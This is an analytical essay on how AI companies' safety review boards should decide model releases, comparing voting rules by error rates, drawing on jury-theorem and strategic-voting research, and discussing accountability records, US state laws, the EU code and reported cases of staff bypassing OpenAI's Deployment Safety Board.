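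If a single objection blocks a release, the board releases an unsafe model only when all seven members miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. But the board also blocks 79% of safe models, because at least one member objects to them.

| What blocks a release | Wrongful release | Wrongful block | Cheapest rule if a wrongful release costs, relative to a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|---|
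| One objection (everyone has a veto) | 0.02% | 79% | 925 to 8,600 times as much |
| Two objections | 0.4% | 42% | 99 to 925 times as much |
| Three objections (release needs two thirds) | 2.9% | 15% | 11 to 99 times as much |
| Four objections (majority rule) | 12.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 to 11 times as much |
| Seven objections (a block must be unanimous) | 92% | 0.001% | less than about 1% as much |
| The chair's own judgement | 30% | 20% | never |

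A majority vote produces fewer errors of both kinds than a chair who is as good a judge as the other members but decides alone, as the chair's row assumes. A chair who asks the other six for their views can count the objections and apply whichever threshold suits the case, so in principle she can do as well as any voting rule.

The calculation also assumes that members are equally likely to object under every rule. A member might object less often if her objection alone would stop a launch, and executives might appoint people who rarely object. But members' chance of objecting to an unsafe model would have to fall from 70% to about 26% before a board with individual vetoes released as many unsafe models as the original board did under majority rule.

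### Choosing a rule from the costs

The last column of the table assumes that one model in ten is unsafe. Let *H* and *D* be the harms from a wrongful release and a wrongful block, as before, and let *s* be the share of models that are unsafe. When exactly *j* members object, blocking the model has the better expected result if

*s* × P(*j* if unsafe) × *H* > (1 − *s*) × P(*j* if safe) × *D*

An unsafe model gets exactly two objections 2.5% of the time, and a safe one 27.5% of the time, which is 11 times as often. Because there are also nine safe models for every unsafe one, the odds are about 99 to 1 that a model with two objections is safe. Blocking it is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful release is at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful block.

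In the earlier example, a dangerous release cost 1,000 times as much as a month's delay ($10 billion against $10 million), so one objection should be enough to delay the release. If the board were deciding whether to cancel a model worth $2 billion, a dangerous release would cost only five times as much as cancelling, and majority rule would be best. A company could sensibly use both rules, letting any member postpone a release for a month but requiring a majority to cancel it.

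The answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, a ratio of 1,000 means requiring three objections instead of one. Two people who agree about how bad each kind of mistake is may therefore disagree about whether members should have vetoes, because they disagree about how often the company builds unsafe models.

### When everyone reads the same evaluation

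If every member relies on the same evaluation report and the evaluators forgot to test for a dangerous ability, the whole board may miss it.

Suppose that half the time the members judge independently, as before, and half the time they all share one judgement, which is as reliable as a single member's. When they share a judgement, an unsafe model gets past all seven with probability 0.3. With individual vetoes, the overall chance of a wrongful release rises from 0.02% to 15%. Under majority rule it rises from 12.6% to 21%. The chance of a wrongful block falls from 79% to about 50% with vetoes and rises from 3.3% to 12% under majority rule.

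When members share a judgement, either all seven object or nobody does, so every voting rule gives the same result. In this simple model, shared judgement therefore halves the differences between the rules without changing which rule has the lowest expected loss. It also keeps wrongful releases at 15% or more under every voting rule in the table, even if the company adds a hundred members who read the same report.

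Better evidence can reduce wrongful releases under either rule. If a second, separate evaluation reduced the shared cases from half to a quarter, wrongful releases would fall from 15% to 7.5% with vetoes and from 21% to 17% under majority rule. A company that gives every member a veto because one of them might notice a problem should therefore also give members different evidence to review.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

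The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, concerns groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. In its standard form, it assumes an odd number of members who judge independently, vote according to their own judgement and are each right with the same probability, above one half. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each member recognises an unsafe model 70% of the time, a majority recognises it 78% of the time with three members, 87% with seven and 97% with 21.

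If members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse under majority vote. Suppose a model's dangerous ability rarely shows up in tests, so each member recognises it only 40% of the time. A seven-member board voting by majority then catches the danger 29% of the time, and a 21-member board only 17%. Members might be right more than half the time about ordinary products but less than half the time about an unfamiliar kind of danger, where the board's decision matters most.

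A large board can release fewer unsafe models if it lowers the number of objections needed to block a release. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) points out that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly however fallible they are, provided their decisions are better than random. The paper argues that the cost of having so many people decide prevents such perfection. Members in this example do better than random, since each objects to 40% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. If seven objections out of 21 were enough to block a release, the board would release about 20% of unsafe models, compared with 83% under majority rule, and would block about 11% of safe ones.

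### Approvals in series and in parallel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared how two extreme organisational structures affect an organisation's mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, as when both the review board and the chief executive must approve a model before release. In a polyarchy, any one of several people or firms can accept a project alone. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but also reject more good ones.

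Suppose a board decides by majority, and an executive who is as good a judge as one member must also approve the release. If her judgement is independent of theirs, wrongful releases fall from 12.6% to 3.8%, but wrongful blocks rise from 3.3% to 23%. Without her, the board could get fewer of both errors (2.9% wrongful releases and 15% wrongful blocks) by blocking any model that received at least three objections. The two-stage process wastes information if the executive learns only that the board approved the model, because she can't treat a four-to-three approval more cautiously than a unanimous one.

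Parallel approval has the opposite effect. If either the board or the executive could approve the release alone, wrongful releases would rise to 39% and wrongful blocks would fall below 1%. A company could create this arrangement by accident if two divisions each had their own reviewers and a team that one refused could go to the other.

The chance of an unsafe release grows with the number of companies that could make one. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and a release by any one would do the harm. Each has a seven-member board, and each member has a 30% chance of wrongly voting to release, independently of all the others. If the boards decide by majority, there is a 49% chance that at least one releases its model. If every member has a veto, the chance is about 0.1%. A voting rule that seems strict enough for one company may therefore be too lenient for an industry.

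In an earlier working paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible. They were writing about economic projects in general, where a bad investment usually hurts its backers most. Their judgement doesn't easily apply to an AI model that could do far more harm to outsiders than it could earn for its developer.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best size for a committee and the best level of consensus to require. They weighed the two errors, accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones, against the cost of evaluating projects more extensively. For an AI board, more extensive evaluation takes up the time of senior staff who have other jobs.

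### Why a member might ignore her own doubts

All these calculations assume that members vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who all want the right verdict may still have a reason to vote against what they believe. Their argument applies to any group that needs unanimity to act, including a board that must be unanimous to release a model.

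Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe, and that all seven members consider releasing an unsafe model five times as bad as blocking a safe one. Each member would want to block any model with more than a one in six (about 17%) chance of being unsafe. One member has doubts about a model. Based on her evidence alone, it has a 28% chance of being unsafe, so she would block it if the decision were hers.

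But her vote changes the result only if the other six approve, because a single objection stops the release. She should therefore decide as if all six have approved. If her colleagues vote according to their own judgement, all six approve a safe model 26% of the time and an unsafe one only 0.07% of the time. Given six approvals, she should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%, even with her doubts, so she approves it.

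Her colleagues can reason in the same way. If members with doubts often approve, an approval is weaker evidence that the model is safe. If they always approved, it would be no evidence at all, and she would be right to rely on her own doubts again. In this example, the result is stable when a member with doubts objects about 20% of the time. No member could then do better by changing only her own behaviour, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

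| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous approval, if members vote what they believe | 0.02% | 79% |
| Unanimous approval, if members vote strategically | 35% | 25% |
| Majority rule | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| The chair's own judgement | 30% | 20% |

Strategic voting makes the unanimity rule worse than majority rule on both errors, and even slightly worse than a lone chair. Under majority rule, a member's vote matters only when the other six split three to three. That split gives her much less evidence than six approvals would, so with the harm assigned to each error here, she still does best to vote her own judgment.

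The effect depends on a mismatch between the rule and how bad the members think each kind of error is. If they thought a wrongful release was 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, a 0.1% chance of danger would be just enough to justify an objection, and unanimity would work as intended. A company that gives vetoes to members who don't think the danger warrants them may get much less protection than it expects.

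Having members vote one after another wouldn't solve the problem. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione (2000) found the same predictions whether jurors vote in sequence or all at once.

### What discussion changes

Jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model vote without talking to each other. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added two features of real trials. Jurors can communicate before they vote, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. He found that with either feature, under fairly general conditions, there is an equilibrium in which jurors vote for the verdict they believe is right. Unanimity then makes errors less likely than any other rule does.

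After a mistrial, the prosecution can try again, so a juror who holds out doesn't necessarily free a guilty defendant for good. An AI board could copy this by sending the model back for another month of testing when a member objects. In the example, a mistaken objection would then cost $10 million instead of $2 billion, and a member with doubts would have reason to object. A temporary veto may therefore also encourage members to vote honestly.

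Coughlan modelled communication as a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. According to *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), he found that members reveal their information truthfully in the poll only if their preferences are close enough. For example, members who put the cost ratio in the first table anywhere between 1.1 and 11 all want to block a model with four objections and release one with three. They have no reason to mislead each other, because they would all make the same decision once they knew how many members had doubts.

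Suppose instead that one member puts the ratio at 50 and wants to block any model with three objections. If three colleagues report doubts and she has none, she can stop the release by inventing a fourth. Her colleagues may expect this and give her reports less weight, even when her doubts are real. But Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, found that members with different preferences can share everything they know in a theoretical model where information is structured differently.

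Gerardi and Yariv went further by allowing any form of discussion before the vote, including several rounds and private messages. They proved that, with such discussion, all non-unanimous voting rules allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes. On a seven-member jury, for instance, any equilibrium outcome that is possible when two votes are enough to convict is also possible when six are needed.

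Their proof describes one way this could work. The members first report what they know, settle on a decision, and then all vote for it. One round of public statements is enough for the discussion. Because the vote is unanimous and the rule doesn't require unanimity, no single member can change the result by voting differently. A member may still have a reason to lie during the discussion, but that reason depends on how her information would affect the decision, not on the voting threshold.

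In one example, four jurors each have evidence that is right three quarters of the time. Two of them want to convict if the chance of guilt is above 40%, and the other two only if it is above 60%. If two votes are enough to convict, the jurors can follow a plan, without discussion, to convict whenever at least two of the first three have evidence of guilt. The plan fails if three votes are needed. The fourth juror would then always have to vote to convict, and his vote would matter only when exactly two of the others had evidence of guilt. If his own evidence pointed to innocence, the chance of guilt would be only 50%, below the 60% he requires.

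Discussion lets the plan work under both rules. The fourth juror learns only that at least two of the other three have evidence of guilt. Sometimes all three do, so even if his own evidence points to innocence, the chance of guilt is 64% and he is willing to convict.

Under a unanimity rule, any member can still vote against the agreed decision after the discussion, so each must still want that decision when they vote. Fewer outcomes can meet this extra condition. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* treats the equivalence result as some support for the optimistic view that rational discussion could make the voting rule unnecessary.

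An AI company's threshold may still matter, because the theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, and two boards with different thresholds could settle into different habits. The theorem is also weaker when some members have already made up their minds. Gerardi and Yariv imagine a jury of 12 in which nine members want to acquit, three want to convict, and nobody has any private information. If each member votes for the verdict he wants, the jury convicts if conviction takes three votes and acquits if it takes four.

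Gerardi and Yariv rule out cases like this by assuming that what the other members know could persuade any member in either direction. This still allows wide disagreement. If 12 jurors each have evidence that is right two thirds of the time, the assumption holds even if one juror needs only slightly more than a 0.1% chance of guilt to convict and another needs almost 99.9%. It fails if a product executive has decided to approve the launch whatever the tests find.

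Other research that allows discussion is less favourable to unanimity than Coughlan's. Gerardi and Yariv describe a model by David Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which three committee members send public messages at the same time and then vote. Members shared more information and made fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought".

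### Strategic voting in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested whether people reason this carefully about a vote. Groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball from the jar, and its colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. One jar stood for a guilty defendant and the other for an innocent one. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some held a straw poll first.

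Under unanimity without a straw poll, people who had seen an "innocent" ball voted to convict, against their own evidence, 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicted 31% and 65%.

The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Contrary to its prediction, they convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Part of the reason may be that a wrong conviction under unanimity requires every member to vote for it. If people with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 65% of the time and the others always do, a group of six convicts an innocent defendant about 19% of the time. If those with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 48% of the time, the figure falls to about 7%.

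Gerardi and Yariv report that people in the straw polls tended to reveal what they had seen, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicted. This suggests that members of a real board would share some but not all of their doubts before a vote, although the participants each had only one coloured ball to report and none was contradicting a manager.

Alan Blinder and John Morgan (2000) gave groups a statistical puzzle and a simulated monetary-policy problem, and let them talk before voting. According to Gerardi and Yariv, the groups did not take significantly longer to decide under unanimity than under majority rule. But members of each group shared the same goal, so the result may not apply to a board divided between safety staff and product managers.

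### Data that could settle the question

To choose between these models, researchers would need to know how often members of real review boards object to safe and unsafe AI models, and how often members make the same mistake. A company could start by recording each member's private judgement before the discussion, the evidence she had read and her final vote.

Researchers could use members' first votes to help estimate how independently they judge. In the seven-member example, with one model in ten unsafe, all the members would initially agree on about 20% of models if they judged independently, and on about 60% if they shared one judgement half the time. A high rate of agreement could also mean that most cases were easy, so researchers would need to compare cases of similar difficulty.

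Finding out which decisions were wrong would be harder. A company may never learn whether a model it held back was safe, and the harm from one it released may take years to appear or be hard to trace. Unsafe models may also be too rare for researchers to compare the rules. They would need about 115 unsafe models reviewed under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between majority rule (12.6% wrongful releases) and a three-objection threshold (2.9%). If one model in ten were unsafe, that would mean more than 1,000 reviews per rule.

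Companies could get an answer sooner by testing their boards on models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Researchers could prepare models with hidden dangerous abilities, write realistic evaluation reports about them and mix these with reports on harmless models. They would randomly assign each board a decision rule and privately ask each member how likely each model was to be dangerous. If members with the same private estimate voted to approve more models under unanimity than under majority rule, that would be direct evidence of strategic voting. Members might behave differently if they knew that no real launch depended on their votes, so the most useful tests would look like ordinary cases.

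## Who answers for the decision

The records researchers would need to compare decision rules would also help outsiders find out who was responsible for a release. Some think a company should make responsibility clear by naming a single executive who makes the decision and has to defend it. Others think a group should decide and the company should record what each member thought.

### The problem of many hands

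In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for what a modern state does, because so many officials contribute to its decisions in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. AI companies have it too. An evaluator chooses the tests, a product manager sets the launch date, the board reads a summary, and an executive approves the release. If someone then uses the model in an attack, each of them can point to something another person did.

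In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson argues for judging each person separately, by asking whether her act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group. The first can punish an executive for a danger that her staff hid from her, and the second treats a board member who fought the release like one who pushed for it.

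Ignorance and lack of choice are not always valid excuses. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. Failing to foresee the exact mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, a chief executive who rewards staff for launching quickly should expect some of them to rush the safety tests. Officials who say they had no choice usually could choose between bad options, such as missing a launch date or approving a model with weak safeguards.

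Voting makes it harder to say who caused a decision. Suppose a seven-member board approves a release five to two under majority rule. If any one of the five had voted no, the release would still have passed four to three, so each of them can say that her vote made no difference. Thompson answers that if this excuse clears one person, it clears everyone. He would count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that were enough to produce the outcome. If any one of the five votes is removed, each of the remaining four becomes necessary, so all five members helped cause the release.

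Under a unanimity rule, nobody has this excuse, because each member could have stopped the release alone. Under consensus, a silent member could at least have sent the case to the co-chairs. When the chair decides, the other members can truthfully say the decision wasn't theirs, but they are still responsible for their advice.

The decision rule also affects how much outsiders can infer. The table applies when outsiders know the rule, the seven members' names and the outcome, every member took part, and releases wait for approval.

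| Rule | If the company releases the model | If the board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | all seven approved | at least one did not approve, but not which |
| Consensus, with disputes passed to the co-chairs | nobody kept objecting, or the co-chairs overruled whoever did | the members agreed to refuse, or the co-chairs decided to |
| Majority | at least four approved, but not which | at least four did not approve, but not which |
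| Chair decision | the chair approved, whatever the others thought | the chair refused, whatever the others thought |

If a board must be unanimous, every member must have approved any release, but it may not be clear who blocked one. When the chair decides, it is clear who made the decision either way, but not what the other members knew. Even a single decider may be hard to identify if the decision can be delegated, as it can by OpenAI's chief executive, so outsiders who know the rule may still not know who decided.

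### When nobody's view matches the decision

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members are.

When a board votes on several questions separately, it can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose a three-member board will release a model only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards work. The first member believes both, the second believes only that the tests were thorough, and the third believes only that the safeguards work. Each question gets two yes votes, so the board releases the model, although two of its three members would have held it back. In its written reasons, the board would say it was satisfied on both points, but only one member was.

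Braham and van Hees think people conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible. In this example at least, the second and third members aren't obviously blameless, since either could have asked for a vote on the release itself. A company can prevent the problem by always holding that final vote and recording how each member answered every question.

### One name or several

An executive named as the decision-maker can't tell a legislator or journalist that the committee decided. But outsiders can't judge how much she is to blame unless they also know whether she read the test results and heard the objections.

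People can answer those questions from the record of a group decision, but only if the record is detailed. When a company announces that "the board approved the model" but keeps the members and their votes secret, outsiders learn less than they would from an executive's signature. They can learn much more if the company records who objected and why.

The two views can therefore be combined by having one person make the decision and the company record the advice she received and who disagreed with it. This seems better than one person signing off alone or an anonymous vote. The decision still rests with an executive who may have reasons to favour a release, so this argument supports making her responsible but doesn't show that she would decide best.

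### What a board can write down

A board can record anything from only the outcome to a signed statement by each member. The table compares five kinds of record with what OpenAI has promised in its Preparedness Framework.

| Record | What a reader learns | Who can read it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | whether the company released the model | the public, if it released the model; a refusal may stay internal |
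| Reasons | why the company accepted the risk | the public, for major releases and with possible redactions; staff can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation |
| Vote count | how divided the members were | no promise to keep one |
| Named votes | who approved and who objected | no promise to keep them |
| Written dissents | what the objectors warned about | no promise to keep them |

OpenAI promises to document the decision and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the relevant reports made to the group, which show what information the members had. The directors' Safety and Security Committee could presumably ask for the full file, including any votes or dissents the SAG chose to record.

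Employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, while the public gets the company's reasoning for the deployment decision and any other decisive context. If the SAG recommended releasing a model only to verified security firms and the chief executive released it to everyone, an employee who read the summary could spot the difference, but an outsider might never learn that the SAG had recommended something else.

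Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also gives regulators the results of its risk assessments in what European rules call a Model Report. It documents why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Stating these conditions makes the reasons easier to check later. For example, if a company writes that a release is acceptable as long as monitoring catches misuse within an hour, an auditor can check whether the monitoring is that fast.

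An AI company could also publish a dissent anonymously, as Meta's Oversight Board does, and give the dissenter's name only to directors and auditors. On a small board, though, colleagues could often guess who wrote it.

### Written dissents as evidence

After an accident, people may remember their doubts as stronger than they were, or forget that anyone else had doubts. A dissent written before the release avoids both problems. It also prevents an executive who received it from claiming she didn't know of the doubts, so the company should record both its contents and when she received it.

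However, a correct dissent is weak evidence of good judgement if the member dissents often. Suppose a member dissents from 30 of 40 releases, and one of the 40 later causes serious harm. If she had chosen her 30 at random, there would have been a 75% chance that she dissented from the harmful one. For a member who dissented from only two releases, the chance would be 5%, so a correct dissent from her would be much stronger evidence that she had noticed something. Companies should keep a record of every dissent, including the mistaken ones, because nobody can make this comparison without them.

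The product team can investigate a specific objection before the launch, and others can check it afterwards. An example is "The monitoring can't detect an attacker who splits a task across several accounts." An objection like "I am not comfortable with this release" is too vague to check, because it fits almost any later disaster.

A company's lawyers may discourage written objections, because someone suing the company could use them in court. This risk is real, and it may lead objectors to raise their concerns only in conversation. But without a written record, the company would also find it harder to prove that it considered a warning and had good reasons for going ahead.

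### What the law requires

The three American state laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice mostly require companies to describe their own procedures. They don't specify whether a company should decide by consensus, vote or an executive's order. The table covers duties on the largest developers.

| Text | Decision rule | Responsible person | Record | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
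| California's SB 53 | none | none named | published framework and a report on each new model | none |
| New York's RAISE Act | none | contacts for official inquiries only | published framework and a report on each new model | none |
| Illinois's SB 315 | none | contacts for official inquiries; auditors assess the role of senior staff | published framework, a report on each new model and an audit report | yearly from 2028 |
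| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | none | company must allocate responsibilities | report to regulators on how the company decided | assurance and outside evaluation, but no fixed yearly audit |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their "internal governance practices" and how they review risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. A company could meet this requirement by describing its voting rule in full, but a general description of its review process would apparently also be enough.

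The report on each new model must summarize the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to record who approved the release or whether anyone objected. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify the redactions.

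A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives some legal force to a published decision rule. If a company's framework required five of seven board members to approve a release, and the company released a model with four approvals, the attorney general could sue. But this also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a phrase such as Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" leaves much less to enforce.

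California also protects staff who report certain dangers. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report anonymously. Reports go to officers and directors at least quarterly, except to anyone accused of wrongdoing in them. A reviewer who lost a vote could therefore reach the directors without her manager's permission. She would need to believe in good faith that the company had broken the law or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger, so ordinary disagreement with the board wouldn't be enough.

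*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York finished amending its law in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". Developers must also give the state three named contacts to answer official inquiries. They don't have to be the people who approve releases, and the state doesn't publish their contact details. The office that enforces the law may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for decision rules or vote counts without a new act.

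Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent yearly audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version printed before the governor signed it, requires auditors to assess a company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could reasonably ask whether a head of safety has the authority her title suggests. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, which could include records of votes and dissents, but the law does not require a board to create those records.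 The company can make the auditor read sensitive files on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The regulators' copy may be redacted too, so an auditor could see a vote recorded by name that regulators and the public would not.

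Companies can choose to sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring the most serious risks, and for checking that these arrangements work. It comes closest of the four texts to requiring companies to disclose a decision rule, because signatories must tell regulators how they decided to proceed with a model.

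In response to these rules, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU code, without naming a responsible person. It lists the officers who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and preparedness. OpenAI's rule for approving releases appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so it's unclear whether California could penalise the company for breaking it.

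### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

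Thompson recommends making particular people responsible for monitoring how an organisation makes decisions and for fixing defects in the process. If they neglect that job and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many others contributed. At an AI company, a committee of directors could be responsible for making sure that objections reach the person who approves a release.

Thompson thinks overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, and he warns that these aims can conflict. People often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it, and those friendships can make them less independent. Outside directors may be independent but poorly informed if they know only what executives tell them. Giving the committee the original dissents along with the executives' summary would help inform them.

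### Careful or defensive

The argument for recording named votes is that people prepare better when they may have to explain themselves. A member who knows an auditor could ask why she approved a model has a reason to read the whole report and question its weak points. The Federal Reserve transcript study provides some support for this. Publishing the transcripts led less experienced members to prepare more, although it also led them to take less part in the debate.

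The argument against letting outsiders read named votes is that members would try to protect themselves instead of making the best decision. The public can see a harmful release but rarely learns about a safe model that a board held back, so members might avoid blame by rejecting models they believed were safe.

This argument depends heavily on who can see the votes. If only executives can, a member may worry more about annoying the person who decides her promotion, and vote yes. Named votes could therefore make some boards too cautious and others too compliant. Showing the votes to directors and auditors but not to the members' managers should reduce both pressures, though it can be hard to keep votes secret inside a company.

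Investigators can also be afraid to assign blame. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that doing so would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds this political calculation understandable but thinks it had serious drawbacks, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers. A company that prepared records before anything went wrong would at least not have to decide whom to name during a scandal.

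Companies could test which effect is stronger with an experiment like the one for comparing decision rules, using models already known to be dangerous or harmless. They would randomly choose the cases in which directors and auditors see named votes, and tell review board members beforehand. If naming made members more careful, their private estimates of the danger should be more accurate in those cases.

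If voting under their own names made members defensive, their votes would change but their risk estimates would not improve. The change could still bring their votes closer to company policy. Suppose the policy is to hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of disaster, but members who vote anonymously tend to approve models with up to a 3% chance. They would follow the policy better if named voting lowered their limit to 1%, but if it lowered the limit to 0.1%, they would block models that the policy allows.

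Outsiders wouldn't need the names to follow the results. Companies could publish yearly totals of models reviewed, refused and delayed, and of split votes and written dissents, along with the results of the comparison between named and anonymous voting. The figures on refusals and delays would be especially useful because they would give the public some idea of how often boards stop a release.

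## What happens when a board is bypassed or overruled

Staff can release a model without review, give the board an incomplete account of it, or go ahead after the board has objected. The more often this happens, the less it matters whether the board decides by majority, consensus or unanimity. Yearly totals of refused and delayed models would leave out any model that never reached the board.

The seven-member example gives a rough idea of how much less. Let *b* be the share of unsafe models that skip review, *r* the chance that the board approves an unsafe model it does review, and *o* the share of its refusals that executives override. If the three are independent of each other, the company stops an unsafe model with probability

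(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *o*)

With no bypasses or overrides, majority rule stops 87% of unsafe models and individual vetoes stop almost all of them. If one unsafe model in five skips review and executives override a quarter of refusals, majority rule stops 52% and individual vetoes stop 60%. Ending the bypasses but not the overrides would raise the majority-rule figure to 66%, a larger gain than giving every member a veto.

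A product team has more reason to skip a board if any one member can stop a launch. Suppose 10% of unsafe models skip review under majority rule and 25% skip it when each member has a veto, with no overrides. The company then stops 79% of unsafe models under majority rule and 75% with vetoes. Executives may also find it easier to override a refusal when only one member objected, and a board with vetoes would issue many such refusals.

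How often companies bypass or overrule their review boards is unknown. Outsiders know of only a handful of cases, which came out through a lawsuit, a public resignation or a leak. These cases can illustrate how a company gets around its reviewers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. In an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them. The companies also agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its first release or a later deployment.

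Staff prepared files for the board that recorded how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial testing. The board reviewed several models, among them GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on a model, since a product can have safeguards that the model lacks.

Microsoft's description of the joint DSB names no members and gives no quorum, voting rule, tie-break or procedure for disagreements between the two companies. Suppose each company had three seats and its members always voted together. Either company could stop a release if approval needed four votes, but neither could stop a release the other wanted if blocking it needed four. Microsoft called the process a "pre-release review", which suggests that releases had to wait for the board.

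In 2022, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the incident in May 2026 to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself didn't present a huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents and have safety processes that people followed reliably, because the technology was becoming more powerful.

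A New Yorker investigation gave more detail. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft's spokesperson at first told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

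The DSB never got to vote, so no voting rule could have helped. If OpenAI did advise against the test, it had no way to enforce that advice on a partner that already had the model. The two companies could have enforced the review with a technical control, such as requiring a recorded DSB approval before anyone could connect a new model to a public product. That would have made a bypass harder to carry out and much harder to deny.

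Staff who are confident that a test is harmless may see little point in waiting for a review. If they skip it, the people who want to run the test also decide whether it's harmless, and the board finds out whether they were right only after the public has started using the model. This weakens any defence of Microsoft based on Campbell's view that the risk was low.

### The model Murati sent to review

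Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a model to bypass the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati testified that she then made sure the board reviewed the model.

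If her account is right, the review took place because one senior executive doubted what her boss had told her and had the standing to act on it. A more junior employee might have taken his word for it, and the board might never have learned that there was a model to review. A company can easily reduce this risk by accepting an exemption only if the lawyers send it to the board themselves, in writing, so that nobody has to decide whether to trust a colleague's summary of legal advice.

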